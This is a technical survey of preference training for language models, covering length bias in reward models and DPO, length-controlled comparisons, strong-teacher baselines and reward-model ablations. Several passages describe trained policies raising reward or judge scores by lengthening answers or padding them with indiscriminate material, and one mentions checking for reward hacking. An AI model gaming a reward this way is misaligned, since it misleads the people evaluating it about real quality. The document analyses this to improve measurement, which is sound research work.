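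The experiments used 7-billion-parameter Llama models, PPO and three datasets. WebGPT has questions with human labels, Stack has technical questions with labels based on upvotes, and RLCD has conversations in which a model was instructed to write better and worse answers. PPO lengthened the answers on all three, most on WebGPT, where the average rose from 100 tokens to 230. The models and the judges that compared them are long out of date, so the results are of historical interest, but the tests can be used on any pipeline with a reward model.

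### Comparing rewards at similar lengths

Suppose a reward model scores 100 answers from before training and 100 from after.

| | Short answers | Long answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80, scoring 0 | 20, scoring 1 | 0.20 |
| After training | 20, scoring 0.1 | 80, scoring 1.1 | 0.90 |

The average reward rises by 0.70 after training, but it rises by only 0.10 among short answers and by the same amount among long ones. That 0.10, or 14% of the gain, is the part not due to length. The other 0.60 comes from the model writing more long answers, which already scored higher than short ones before training.

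Singhal and colleagues call the within-bucket part the non-length reward gain. With many buckets, it is

$$\text{NRG} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\big(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\big),$$

where $\bar r_b$ is the average reward in bucket $b$, $n_b$ is the number of answers in it from both policies, and $N$ is the total. With buckets 20 tokens wide, the non-length share of the reward gain was 2% on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

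The WebGPT figure is less reliable than it looks, because few answers from before and after PPO had similar lengths. Tripling the KL penalty kept the answers shorter, but the share with similar lengths still rose to only 15%. The group of short answers may also cover different questions after training, such as the few that need only a one-line reply. Comparing the two policies' answers to the same prompt would avoid this problem.

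The test also divides up the reward, which isn't the same as quality. If a reward model scores long answers higher because they explain more, the test still attributes the higher scores to length.

### Rewarding length alone

To find out whether the learned reward was needed at all, Singhal and colleagues replaced it with

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|,$$

where $L$ is a target length of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The reward is highest at the target and falls on both sides. On WebGPT, answers of 78 and 234 tokens would both score 0.5. For comparison, they also took eight answers from the untouched SFT model and kept the longest. The table gives win rates against ordinary SFT answers, with average lengths in tokens.

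| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
| PPO, learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO, length only | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO, length only, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts per dataset, the margin of error is about four points, so the learned reward and the length-only reward are indistinguishable. These judges detected no effect from anything besides length that the reward model had learned from its preference pairs.

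Training on length must have changed something besides length, because a simple preference among the judges for longer answers doesn't fit the results. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest-of-eight answers (last row) were longer than those of the length-only policy but did much worse. On WebGPT, the length-only policy also nearly matched standard PPO, even though its answers were about half as long.

Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty leads the model to lengthen its answers by adding description. Rambling or repeating would be easier, but such text is unlikely under the reference model, so the penalty discourages it. The results partly support this explanation. Removing the penalty lowered the win rate on RLCD from 64% to 51%, but those answers also far exceeded the 120-token target, and on Stack the penalty made no difference.

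The experiment also can't rule out that PPO would have improved these answers a little whatever the reward, since random rewards have improved some models on maths. This matters most on WebGPT, where the length-only policy wrote just 18 more tokens than the SFT model. A run with shuffled length rewards would settle the question.

The tests also give conflicting results for Stack. Length matters least on this dataset according to the bucket test, yet it's the only one where picking the longest answer reproduced the gain. SFT answers on Stack were already close to the length limit, so PPO had to increase reward in other ways, but the extra reward apparently didn't make judges prefer the answers. A high non-length share therefore doesn't prove that the answers are better.

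### Changing the data, the reward model or PPO

Singhal and colleagues next tried to stop the growth in length. In PPO, they strengthened the KL penalty, rescaled the rewards, dropped overlong answers from the updates, and added a term that falls with length. Every successful run still produced longer answers than the SFT model and reached a lower reward than standard PPO. The length penalty failed on WebGPT and Stack, where the reward stopped rising. Rescaling worked best on WebGPT, with a 49% win rate against standard PPO at 128 tokens instead of 230, so about 100 of the extra tokens made almost no difference to the win rate.

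The reward model was the main source of the problem. People preferred the longer answer in only 56% of WebGPT pairs, and the longer answer had more upvotes in only 60% of Stack pairs. But among eight answers to the same prompt, reward correlated with length at 0.72 for WebGPT and 0.55 for Stack, so training had turned a mild tendency into a strong one. On most pairs, the reward model barely distinguished between the answers. When it was confident, it usually favoured the longer answer, including in most of its confident errors.

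Balancing the pairs, so that the chosen answer was as often shorter as longer by a given amount, had very different effects:

- On WebGPT, the correlation disappeared, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%. The reward model seems to have learned little except length.
- On RLCD, the correlation hardly moved (0.67 to 0.62), so balance in the data doesn't guarantee an unbiased reward model.
- On Stack, the correlation disappeared and accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%. The policy trained on this reward wrote shorter answers than the SFT model, 148 tokens on average, and beat standard PPO in 57% of comparisons.

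The Stack result is the study's best evidence that training on a reward can improve answers in ways other than making them longer, since the winning answers were shorter. The less accurate reward model also trained the better policy, so accuracy can be a misleading measure of a reward model's usefulness. Presumably, some of the lost accuracy had come from using length to predict which answer was preferred.

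A milder intervention added pairs in which an answer to the given prompt counted as better than a good answer to a different prompt. The correlation fell by a third to a half on all three datasets with no loss of accuracy, but the resulting policy beat standard PPO only on Stack.

### Current reward models

Reward models can no longer be assumed to prefer longer answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each model compared a correct solution with an incorrect one of about 184 words. The correct solution was either of similar length or padded to an average of 477 words. An older model based on DeBERTa performed close to chance when the lengths were similar, but usually preferred the correct solution when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias, choosing the incorrect solution more often when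 the correct one was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

Standard training can still produce the older bias toward longer answers. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) measured a correlation of 0.53 between length and reward for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on RM-Bench, a reward-model test. The best of the corrections it compared lowered this only to 0.47. The direction of the bias therefore needs checking for each reward model. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses a simple check: it measures accuracy separately on pairs where the better answer is longer and pairs where it is shorter. A model that scores 85% on the first set and 55% on the second is relying on length, which its 70% average doesn't show.

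Current models can make large gains without writing longer answers. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. When rewards were rescaled by length within each group, the score rose from 77.2 to 92.8, while the average length rose only to 1,178. Length can't account for that 15.6-point gain, although other traits that the judge scores highly still could.

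Reasoning models complicate the measurement because much of their output never reaches the judge. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the report on an NVIDIA model, says that responses grew rapidly longer during reinforcement learning, mostly in the reasoning. The reward model received only the final answer, so a bias toward long answers can't have rewarded the extra reasoning directly. The developers then added a bonus for responses that were short relative to others in their group, and set its strength separately for the reasoning and the answer. An ablation should also report reasoning length and answer length separately.

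Removing length can also have side effects. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and a leading reward model, using

$$R'(x,y) = R(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens in } y}{100}$$

with $\lambda$ at 0, 4 or 8 and four seeds for each. The penalty shortened the answers as intended. It also made the policy express more confidence and get fewer open-ended trivia questions right, while multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

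Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. A simpler explanation would also fit. Hedges take up words, so a length penalty favours dropping them, and shorter answers leave less room to work out a fact. On either account, a drop in quality after a length penalty doesn't prove that length had been producing the quality, because the penalty may have damaged something else.

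They also prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a correction that works from one that moves the bias elsewhere. The difference appears only in what the trained policy writes. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that the correction had worked.

### Length in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, but it too lengthened answers on all three of Singhal and colleagues' datasets, from 100 tokens to 164 on WebGPT. Part of the cause may be the loss itself, because the implicit reward is a sum over the answer's tokens:

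$$h_\theta(x,y) = \beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training makes every token in both answers 2% more likely. The implicit reward rises by 0.30 for a 150-token answer and by 0.10 for a 50-token one. The loss therefore falls if the longer answer is the chosen one and rises if the shorter one is, although the policy has learned nothing about which answer is better.

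Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, tested this by selecting two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one where the chosen answer was always longer than the rejected one and one where it was always shorter. They used DPO to train the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 SFT model on each set and averaged its scores on five benchmarks with known answers. The average rose from 49.7 to 51.0 with the first set but fell to 40.6 with the second, mostly because instruction following collapsed.

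Their remedy is down-sampling. If the chosen answer has 150 tokens and the rejected one 50, the loss uses all 50 tokens of the shorter answer and a random 50 of the longer one. This correction prevented the collapse, and the scores became 50.8 and 49.7. But the model started at 49.7, so training on the pairs with shorter chosen answers still produced no gain that these benchmarks could detect. The two sets contain different pairs, and pairs in which the shorter answer won may be less informative in other ways too.

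A longer answer adds more terms to DPO's update, but length also inflates a pair's margin, and DPO gives a pair less weight as its margin grows. The mathematics therefore only partly supports Lu and colleagues' argument that pairs with a longer chosen answer dominate the updates.

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, took a different approach and added a length penalty to the goal from which DPO is derived. The loss becomes

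$$-\log\sigma\Big(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l) + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\Big).$$

In the leaf example, if each word counts as one token and $\alpha$ is 0.01, answer A's 29 extra words add 0.29 to the margin before training begins, so the pair's weight in the first update drops from 0.50 to 0.43. If B were the chosen answer, the weight would instead rise to 0.57. The policy therefore learns less from pairs whose labels a preference for length could explain.

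On HH-RLHF, the chosen answers averaged 80 tokens and the rejected ones 76, yet ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long. The correction removed much of that growth without a significant change in the win rate, even with GPT-4 as judge, so the extra length had contributed little to it.

Park and colleagues also explained why such a small gap in the data could have such a large effect. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the training pairs, but length explained 30–46% of the variation in reward on answers that the trained policy wrote itself. Checking only the preference pairs would therefore have missed the length bias.

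Lu and colleagues compared the corrections on the Tülu model, using AlpacaEval 2. The table shows raw and length-controlled win rates.

| | Raw | Length-controlled | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 5.1 | 10.0 | 262 |
| DPO | 10.7 | 15.0 | 372 |
| DPO with length penalty | 7.5 | 13.4 | 250 |
| DPO with down-sampling | 11.8 | 17.6 | 339 |

With the length penalty, the policy wrote slightly shorter answers than the SFT model and kept 43% of DPO's raw gain and 68% of its length-controlled gain. These shares are rough, but they suggest that DPO on this data taught the model more than to write longer answers. Ordinary DPO also doesn't always make answers much longer. When the same team used it to train Llama 3 8B Instruct, the average answer went from 421 tokens to 422.

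Researchers can also correct for length in the preference pairs without changing the loss. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a DPO model's implicit reward to label new answers from the same model. The chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. They subtracted a small penalty per character from the reward and adjusted it until the chosen answers were on average 21 characters shorter. Even when the average difference is near zero, the labels can still favor long answers to some prompts and short answers to others.

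The simplest change to the loss is to average the log-ratios over each answer's tokens instead of summing them. Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Limite 1B*, a report on a small mathematics model, and set $\beta$ to 5 to make up for the smaller values. They trained on the mathematics part of Olmo 3's preference pairs, in which one answer comes from a large Qwen model and the other from a small one.

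Averaging removes the advantage long answers get from having more tokens, but the policy can still learn to write at length. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, the DPO stage raised scores on all seven mathematics tests, by 4.2 to 9.5 points. With half that limit, three scores rose and four fell. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems, the score rose 6.6 points with the larger limit and fell 4.9 with the smaller one. Before DPO, the limit had hardly mattered. The most likely explanation is that DPO lengthened the reasoning, so more attempts ran out of space before reaching an answer, although the two evaluations also differed in how many problems ran at once. Each problem has a known answer, so a judge's preference for long text can't explain the improvement, and the extra length appears useful here.

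### When a length penalty removes the gain

Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Context*, report a similar case with rewards from a judge model. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions about long documents and tested it on CL-bench, a set of 1,899 such tasks. Each task has a list of requirements (a rubric), and an answer counts as correct only if it meets all of them. After SFT, they used reinforcement learning with the share of requirements met as the reward. The table gives median lengths in tokens.

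| Training | CL-bench | Reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 22.8 | 7,626 | 1,492 |
| SFT, then rubric reward | 24.6 | 10,481 | 2,569 |
| The same with a length penalty | 20.9 | 4,012 | 1,754 |
| SFT, then a reward that also counts fully correct tasks | 22.8 | 14,398 | 2,116 |

The length penalty began at 8,000 tokens of reasoning and grew until the reward reached zero at 16,000. Training with the penalty erased the gain and left the model below its SFT starting point. This is the opposite of what would happen if the extra length were padding. The result makes sense for this task, because the model needs room to find the relevant facts in the document and then address a long list of requirements.

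However, the experiment doesn't quite show that the extra length produced the gain. The penalised model reasoned for only about half as long as the SFT model, so the comparison tests the effect of cutting reasoning below its old level. To test the increase, the penalty would have to hold reasoning near 7,600 tokens. The 1.8-point gain is also smaller than the margin of error for a difference on this test (about 2.7 points if the two results are independent), so it is less reliable than the 3.7-point drop from the penalty.

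Length alone didn't produce gains, either. The run with the longest reasoning, whose reward averaged the share of requirements met and a bonus for meeting all of them, gained nothing over SFT. After training with the standard rubric reward, the model also failed about 2% more often on requirements to avoid made-up content, which suggests that it sometimes met requirements by adding material indiscriminately.

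### Telling an artefact from a means of improvement

Comparing answers of equal length removes part of the gain whether the extra length helps the reader or only raises the score, so it can't distinguish between these cases.

The most useful addition is a score that gives no credit for length, such as accuracy on factual questions. Suppose the policy's win rate under a judge rises from 50% to 60% as its answers double in length, then returns to 50% when they are limited to their old average length. If accuracy stayed at 70% throughout, the gain in win rate was probably an artefact of length. If accuracy rose to 76% with the longer answers and fell back with the shorter ones, the extra length contributed something to accuracy. The limit should hold average length at its old level, not below it as in the CL-bench run. The team should also count hedges and measure confidence, in case the limit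 changed those too.

It also helps to lengthen the old policy's answers until their average length matches the new policy's. A team can ask for more detail or keep the longest of eight answers. If the old policy then matches the new one on both win rate and accuracy, training mainly taught the new policy to write longer answers. That can be a real improvement, but adding a sentence to the prompt would have achieved it. If the old policy matches the new one only on win rate, the judge is rewarding length, and the accuracy gain came from something else in the training. If it matches on neither, longer answers alone don't explain the gain.

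When a team is deciding whether to keep using a reward model, it is worth doing another training run with a reward based only on length. That reward should target the average answer length that the full pipeline reaches. A run with shuffled rewards should accompany it, to show how much training improves the answers regardless of the reward. The same comparison works for a frozen discriminator, because a policy may also learn to raise the discriminator's score by writing longer answers.

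Finally, someone should read the new answers to 50 prompts and mark each sentence with no counterpart in the old answer as useful, redundant or wrong. In the leaf example, a sentence about the tree taking back its nutrients is useful, but a closing offer to explain more about trees is not. If most of the new sentences are redundant, a higher win rate is weak evidence of a better policy, even if the judge is consistent and the confidence interval is narrow.

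## Testing whether a stronger teacher explains the gain

A gain that isn't due to length may still come from a stronger teacher rather than from preference training. Many pipelines take their SFT answers from a weak model and their preference labels from a strong one. If the score rises after the preference stage, the cause could be learning from comparisons or simply the use of a more capable model. Using the strong model in some other way might have worked as well.

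A team can test this by having the strong model answer the same prompts, then training a policy on those answers with SFT alone. If that policy does as well as the one trained on the strong model's preference labels, preference training wasn't needed for the gain.

### GPT-3.5 as teacher, GPT-4 as critic

Sharma and colleagues ran this test in 2024, when popular SFT datasets contained GPT-3.5's answers and newer preference datasets had GPT-4's labels. They took about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, kept the GPT-3.5 answers, and had GPT-4 and Claude answer the same prompts. They then trained base models from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families.

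The runs with SFT alone used all the prompts. The runs with feedback used 10% for SFT and the other 90% for DPO, because Llama 7B had done only slightly better after SFT on all the prompts than after SFT on 10% of them. The critic was also the judge on AlpacaEval, where it compared each policy's answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

| SFT answers | Preference stage | Result |
|---|---|---|
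| GPT-3.5, all prompts | None | Baseline |
| GPT-3.5, 10% of prompts | DPO with GPT-4's labels | Often more than 10 points above the baseline |
| GPT-4, all prompts | None | As good as GPT-3.5 SFT with GPT-4's labels, or better |
| GPT-4, 10% of prompts | DPO with GPT-4's labels | Little or no better than GPT-4 SFT alone |

Using Claude in place of GPT-4 gave the same pattern. For Mistral 7B, DPO with GPT-4's labels raised the win rate of GPT-3.5 SFT by 14.4 points, from about 57% to 71.1%. GPT-4 SFT added either about 20 points or about 23 (the paper's wording is unclear), well above the gain from DPO. PPO added at most 3.4 points, which Sharma and colleagues attribute to their small computing budget.

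"A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models" concludes that the gains from AI feedback were "virtually entirely" due to the weak SFT teacher. But GPT-4 wrote none of the training answers in the run that gained 14.4 points, so its answers can't have caused that gain. The experiment shows that GPT-4's answers could replace its labels, and that the labels added little once the model had been trained on the answers. In factorial terms, the two signals have a large negative interaction.

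### When imitation beats feedback

To explain the result, Sharma and colleagues simulated a bandit problem, in which a policy makes a single choice and receives a reward. The 100 possible actions stand for better and worse answers to a prompt. The teacher usually picks actions around the 80th percentile, and the policy starts around the 40th.

With imitation, the policy learned from 500,000 of the teacher's actions. With feedback, it sampled 500,000 pairs of its own actions, and the true reward determined which action in each pair was labeled better. A Bradley-Terry reward model learned from these labels, and a formula gave the best policy under a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$. Feedback improved the policy, but imitation produced a higher average reward.

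A simplified version shows when this happens. Suppose the policy's choices follow a bell curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and the reward rises by $k$ with each rank. The KL penalty then keeps the shape of the curve and lets its mean rise only to $m + ks^2/\beta$, so imitation wins when

$$m + \frac{k s^2}{\beta} < m_{\text{teacher}}.$$

With $m = 40$, $s = 10$, $k = 0.02$ and $\beta = 0.1$, feedback moves the policy from 40 to 60, short of the teacher's 80. Halving $\beta$ would in theory close the gap, but the starting policy picks an action ranked 80 or higher only about 32 times in a million draws, so a learned reward would be unreliable in that range. With $\beta$ still at 0.1, a policy that starts at 65 would reach 85 and overtake the teacher.

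The bandit simulation explains why GPT-4's answers helped more than its labels did after GPT-3.5 SFT, but not why the labels added so little after GPT-4 SFT. The simulated policy can copy its teacher almost perfectly, but a 7-billion-parameter model can't fully copy GPT-4. If imitation took the real policy only to 65, feedback should have improved it further. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the base models' internal representations may limit what feedback can add, but they didn't test this.

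### Weaknesses of the comparison

The feedback runs also trained on the teacher's text. They paired a teacher's answer with one of the policy's, because this produced better models than pairing two of the policy's answers. When GPT-4 was the teacher, the critic probably preferred GPT-4's answer almost every time, so its labels would have added little beyond "choose the teacher". A control run that always marked the teacher's answer as chosen would have shown how much the labels added. Without that control, the weak result for feedback after GPT-4 SFT may reflect these pairs more than GPT-4's ability as a critic.

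The comparison was also demanding because DPO started from a policy trained on a tenth of GPT-4's answers, while the competing SFT model was trained on all of them. It tests how best to use the remaining 90% of the prompts. Testing whether feedback can improve a finished GPT-4 SFT model would require starting DPO from that model and using new prompts.

The judge may also have favoured the SFT model because it was trained on the judge's own answers. *Preference Leakage* reports more bias from training on a judge's answers than from training on its labels. The win rates weren't corrected for length, so some of GPT-4 SFT's lead could come from longer answers.

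The results also depended on the base model. Llama 7B gained much less from GPT-4's labels than the other models, possibly because its own answers were poor. To test this, Sharma and colleagues swapped the preference data of Llama and Mistral.

| Policy | Pairs with Llama's answers | Pairs with Mistral's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Changing the data moved each score by 2.6 points, within the margin of error, while Mistral led by 23.5 points on both datasets. If these pairs also contained a GPT-3.5 answer, as in the main experiment, half of the text was the same in both datasets, so the swap was a small change. Even so, a team that tested only Llama would have concluded that AI feedback has little effect.

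Sharma and colleagues don't extend their conclusion to human feedback, which has a well-documented advantage over SFT on human-written answers. They suggest that people who have to write thousands of answers may not write good ones, though they can still recognise a good answer. Comparing two answers is also less work for a person than writing one, but it can take more compute for a language model because the critic has to read both answers.

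*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024), which covers summarisation and dialogue, found that AI feedback beat an SFT baseline even when the labelling model was no larger than the policy. A stronger labelling model can't explain that gain, although SFT on better answers might have matched it.

### Newer tests of answers against labels

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) avoids using teacher text in its preference pairs. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote both answers in each pair, and the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored them. In one version, the larger model gave each answer a single overall score, in another it scored four general qualities, such as helpfulness and truthfulness, and in a third it scored the answer against a checklist written for that prompt. A separate run used SFT on the larger model's own answers.

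The table shows results on IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow instructions, and InFoBench, which measures the share of a prompt's requirements that an answer meets.

| Training | IFEval | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| SFT on the larger model's answers | 69.8 | 73.5 |
| DPO, overall scores | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| DPO, scores for four qualities | 74.6 | 80.0 |
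| DPO, checklist scores | 78.6 | 84.1 |

Every training run used the same strong model, so its presence alone can't explain the gain from checklists. Training on its answers made the policy worse, and so did training on its overall scores. The gain depended more on what the model was asked to assess than on having a strong model do the assessing.

The size of the checklist gain is less certain. Programs checked some checklist items, so the larger model wasn't the only source of information. InFoBench also scores answers requirement by requirement, much like the training signal. The 1.3-point gain on IFEval is small enough to be noise.

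The starting model probably explains much of the disagreement with the 2024 result. Sharma and colleagues trained base models, which had a lot to learn from any good answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been through its developer's post-training, and SFT on another model's answers may have undone some of it. With the base version of the same model, SFT on chatbot conversations did help, raising IFEval from 38.7 to 43.1 and InFoBench from 74.8 to 79.5. (*Olmo 3* likewise found that more SFT on a large model's answers hurt a policy that had already completed SFT.)

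Another way to rule out a stronger teacher is to train without one. Huang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks*, had Qwen2.5-7B write medical questions based on published articles, answer them, and grade its own answers with access to the articles. DPO on its best and worst answers raised its score on 500 HealthBench questions from 26.7 to 29.6. Continued training on the articles themselves raised it only to 27.5.

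Huang and colleagues then brought a stronger model into one part of the pipeline at a time. Using it to write the questions or grade the answers made little difference. The policy's own ranking of the two answers already agreed with the stronger model's about 85% of the time, so a better grader had few errors to correct. DPO on pairs of the stronger model's answers lowered the score. But SFT on its best answers, the strong-teacher baseline, did slightly better than the original pipeline, which had improved the policy without any stronger model.

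*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) describes a design that goes further by using a weaker model to criticise the policy's answers. The policy learns to answer as it would have after reading the criticism, so any gain has to come from the criticism or from what the policy already knew.

### Stronger teachers that give weaker policies

The SFT baseline also depends on which strong model writes the answers. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, several teachers answered the same questions about long documents. Kimi-K3, the strongest teacher, scored 27.0 on CL-bench, but the policy trained on its answers scored 19.7. Qwen3.8-2.4T scored 23.9, and the policy trained on its answers scored highest, at 22.8. The policy was a Qwen model, which may have made a Qwen teacher easier to learn from. Using only Kimi-K3 as the teacher would have lowered the SFT baseline by about three points and overstated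 a feedback method's advantage by the same amount.

Subsequent reinforcement learning largely closed the gap between the policies on CL-bench. On CL-bench Life, a related test, the policy first fine-tuned on Qwen's answers still scored higher than the one first fine-tuned on GLM-5.2's (13.8 versus 9.1). The choice of SFT teacher can therefore affect performance on a related task even when it appears to make little difference on the training task.

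More evidence comes from on-policy distillation, in which the policy writes the answers and the teacher scores every token. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) gives a compact comparison with SFT. SFT minimises $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, an average over the answers of the teacher $\pi_T$. On-policy distillation reverses the order and averages over the policy's answers:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\Big].$$

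Suppose the policy begins its answer about autumn leaves with "Cold", which has a probability of 0.40 under the policy and 0.04 under the teacher. That word adds 2.3 to the loss, so training makes it less likely. The policy learns from the teacher's probabilities, even though the teacher doesn't write or compare any answers. On-policy distillation is therefore a useful second baseline when feedback beats SFT, because it also trains on the policy's own answers. It requires access to the teacher's token probabilities.

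Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* that the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use the method. In the paper's experiments on competition mathematics, a teacher's score poorly predicted its usefulness. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately with two 4-billion-parameter teachers of roughly equal ability. The slightly weaker teacher, a base model trained with GRPO, produced the better policy. At the start of training, its most likely next words also overlapped more with the policy's.

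A second experiment started with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy that reinforcement learning had already improved. Distilling it from its earlier version erased the improvement, as expected. Distilling it from a 7-billion-parameter model in the same family, which scored slightly higher than the policy, lowered the policy's score to the same level.

Li and colleagues conclude that a teacher needs reasoning patterns similar to the policy's and knowledge that the policy lacks. The evidence for similarity is better, because they measured the overlap directly, and SFT on the teacher's answers before distillation fixed runs that had failed. They infer the need for new knowledge mainly from teachers that became more useful after reinforcement learning. Those teachers also scored higher, so the effect of new knowledge is hard to separate from the effect of a stronger teacher.

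*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result with the same base model and four teachers. The best teacher was neither the strongest nor the easiest to imitate. The paper's proposed explanation is informativeness, meaning how well the teacher's token scores separate the policy's correct answers from its incorrect ones. A team can measure informativeness before training, but it may not be enough to make a teacher succeed, because Li and colleagues found that even teachers that failed gave scores that rose with correctness.

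A teacher can also appear to help because of the mode it runs in. In self-distillation, the teacher is a frozen copy of the policy that is given the solution to each problem. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) reports that this raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 49.9% to 55.4%. In that run, the teacher used thinking mode, which produces long written reasoning, and the policy didn't. When both used it, accuracy was 49.2%, so access to the solutions wasn't sufficient for the gain. However, the share of correctly formatted answers also fell, from 99% to 86%, so the lower accuracy may partly reflect correct reasoning that wasn't counted.

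### Reading a claimed gain from AI feedback

The evidence now weighs against the general claim that AI feedback mostly makes up for a weak teacher. That explanation remains plausible when a base model learns from poor SFT answers and a much stronger critic then labels its pairs. For models that have already had good post-training, training on a strong model's answers can do harm, while well-designed feedback from the same model helps. Policies can also improve without a stronger model. Experiments still need a strong-teacher baseline because nobody can tell in advance which of these cases applies.

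A reader can check a claimed gain in this order:

1. List every model that helped to make the training data, including any that wrote prompts or scoring criteria. If none is stronger than the SFT teacher, a stronger model can't explain the gain, although length or uninformative training still could.
2. If one is stronger, look for SFT on that model's answers to the same prompts, from the same starting checkpoint and with equal tuning. Without this baseline, the result supports using the stronger model but not any particular way of using it.
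3. If the baseline matches or beats feedback, credit feedback only with what it adds when it follows SFT on the strong model's answers.
4. If the baseline improves on the starting checkpoint but falls short of feedback, the feedback probably contributed something. A judge unrelated to the strong model should confirm the gap.
5. If the baseline falls below the starting checkpoint, it is too weak to settle the matter. Try a teacher closer to the policy, or on-policy distillation, before crediting the feedback.

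For example, suppose SFT on a weak teacher's answers gives a win rate of 52%, and adding a strong critic's labels raises it to 62%. SFT on the strong model's answers gives 61%, and adding the labels raises that to 64%. A paper could truthfully report a ten-point gain from AI feedback, but a team that can already train on the strong model's answers should expect a gain of about three points.

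## Testing what a learned reward model adds

In many pipelines, a critic's labels affect the policy only through a reward model. A team can test what the reward model contributes by replacing its scores and retraining with the same starting policy, prompts, optimiser and budget.

| Replacement | What the comparison isolates | What can confuse it |
|---|---|---|
| A simple rule, such as a length target | Anything the reward model learned beyond that rule | A better rule might have closed the gap |
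| A weaker or stronger reward model | The value of a better reward model | The two often differ in training data and in the spread of their scores |
| The critic itself, scoring each new answer | The effect of passing its judgements through a second model | The critic may give many answers the same score |
| A trusted score, such as an answer key | The quality lost to the reward model's errors | Few tasks have one, and it isn't always the fastest signal to learn from |

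Suppose the SFT model wins 50% of comparisons, and training raises this to 54% with a reward for length alone, 55% with a small reward model, 58% with the full reward model and 61% with a trusted score. Half of the full reward model's eight-point gain then depends on something other than length. The full model gains three points more than the small one, and removing its remaining errors might add another three.

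Researchers can also use a trusted score to check a reward model without replacing it. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a judge model's estimate of whether an answer was correct as the reward, and checked all 25,600 answers from each run against an answer key not used in training. The calibration error, roughly the gap between the estimated and actual chance of being correct, was 7.4 points for the new reward and 14.1 for a more ordinary one. The new reward's average also never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, so there was no sign of reward hacking. But the improvement in the reward only partly carried over to the policy, because neither reward gave a usable signal for some groups of answers.

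### Swapping reward models and critics

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* compares ways to label the same policy's answers for DPO, including two public reward models. The table shows their results alongside those for the single overall score from a 72-billion-parameter critic and for the checklist scores. The Arena-Hard figures are corrected for style and the AlpacaEval figures for length.

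| Source of labels | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.4 | 78.1 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Critic's overall score | 70.3 | 76.1 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Skywork reward model, 27B | 69.5 | 82.0 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model, 8B | 70.4 | 83.5 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Checklist scores | 75.3 | 84.1 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

Both reward models were more useful than the much larger critic on three of the four benchmarks. One reason may be that the critic's scores were coarse. For example, it gave 100 points to both a correct Spanish translation and a garbled one. But the reward models had learned from other data, so the comparison doesn't show what a reward model adds to a particular critic's labels. Testing that would require training a reward model on the critic's labels and having both score the same new answers. The runs also used different pairs,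 because each reward model's run kept only the 40% of pairs with the largest score difference.

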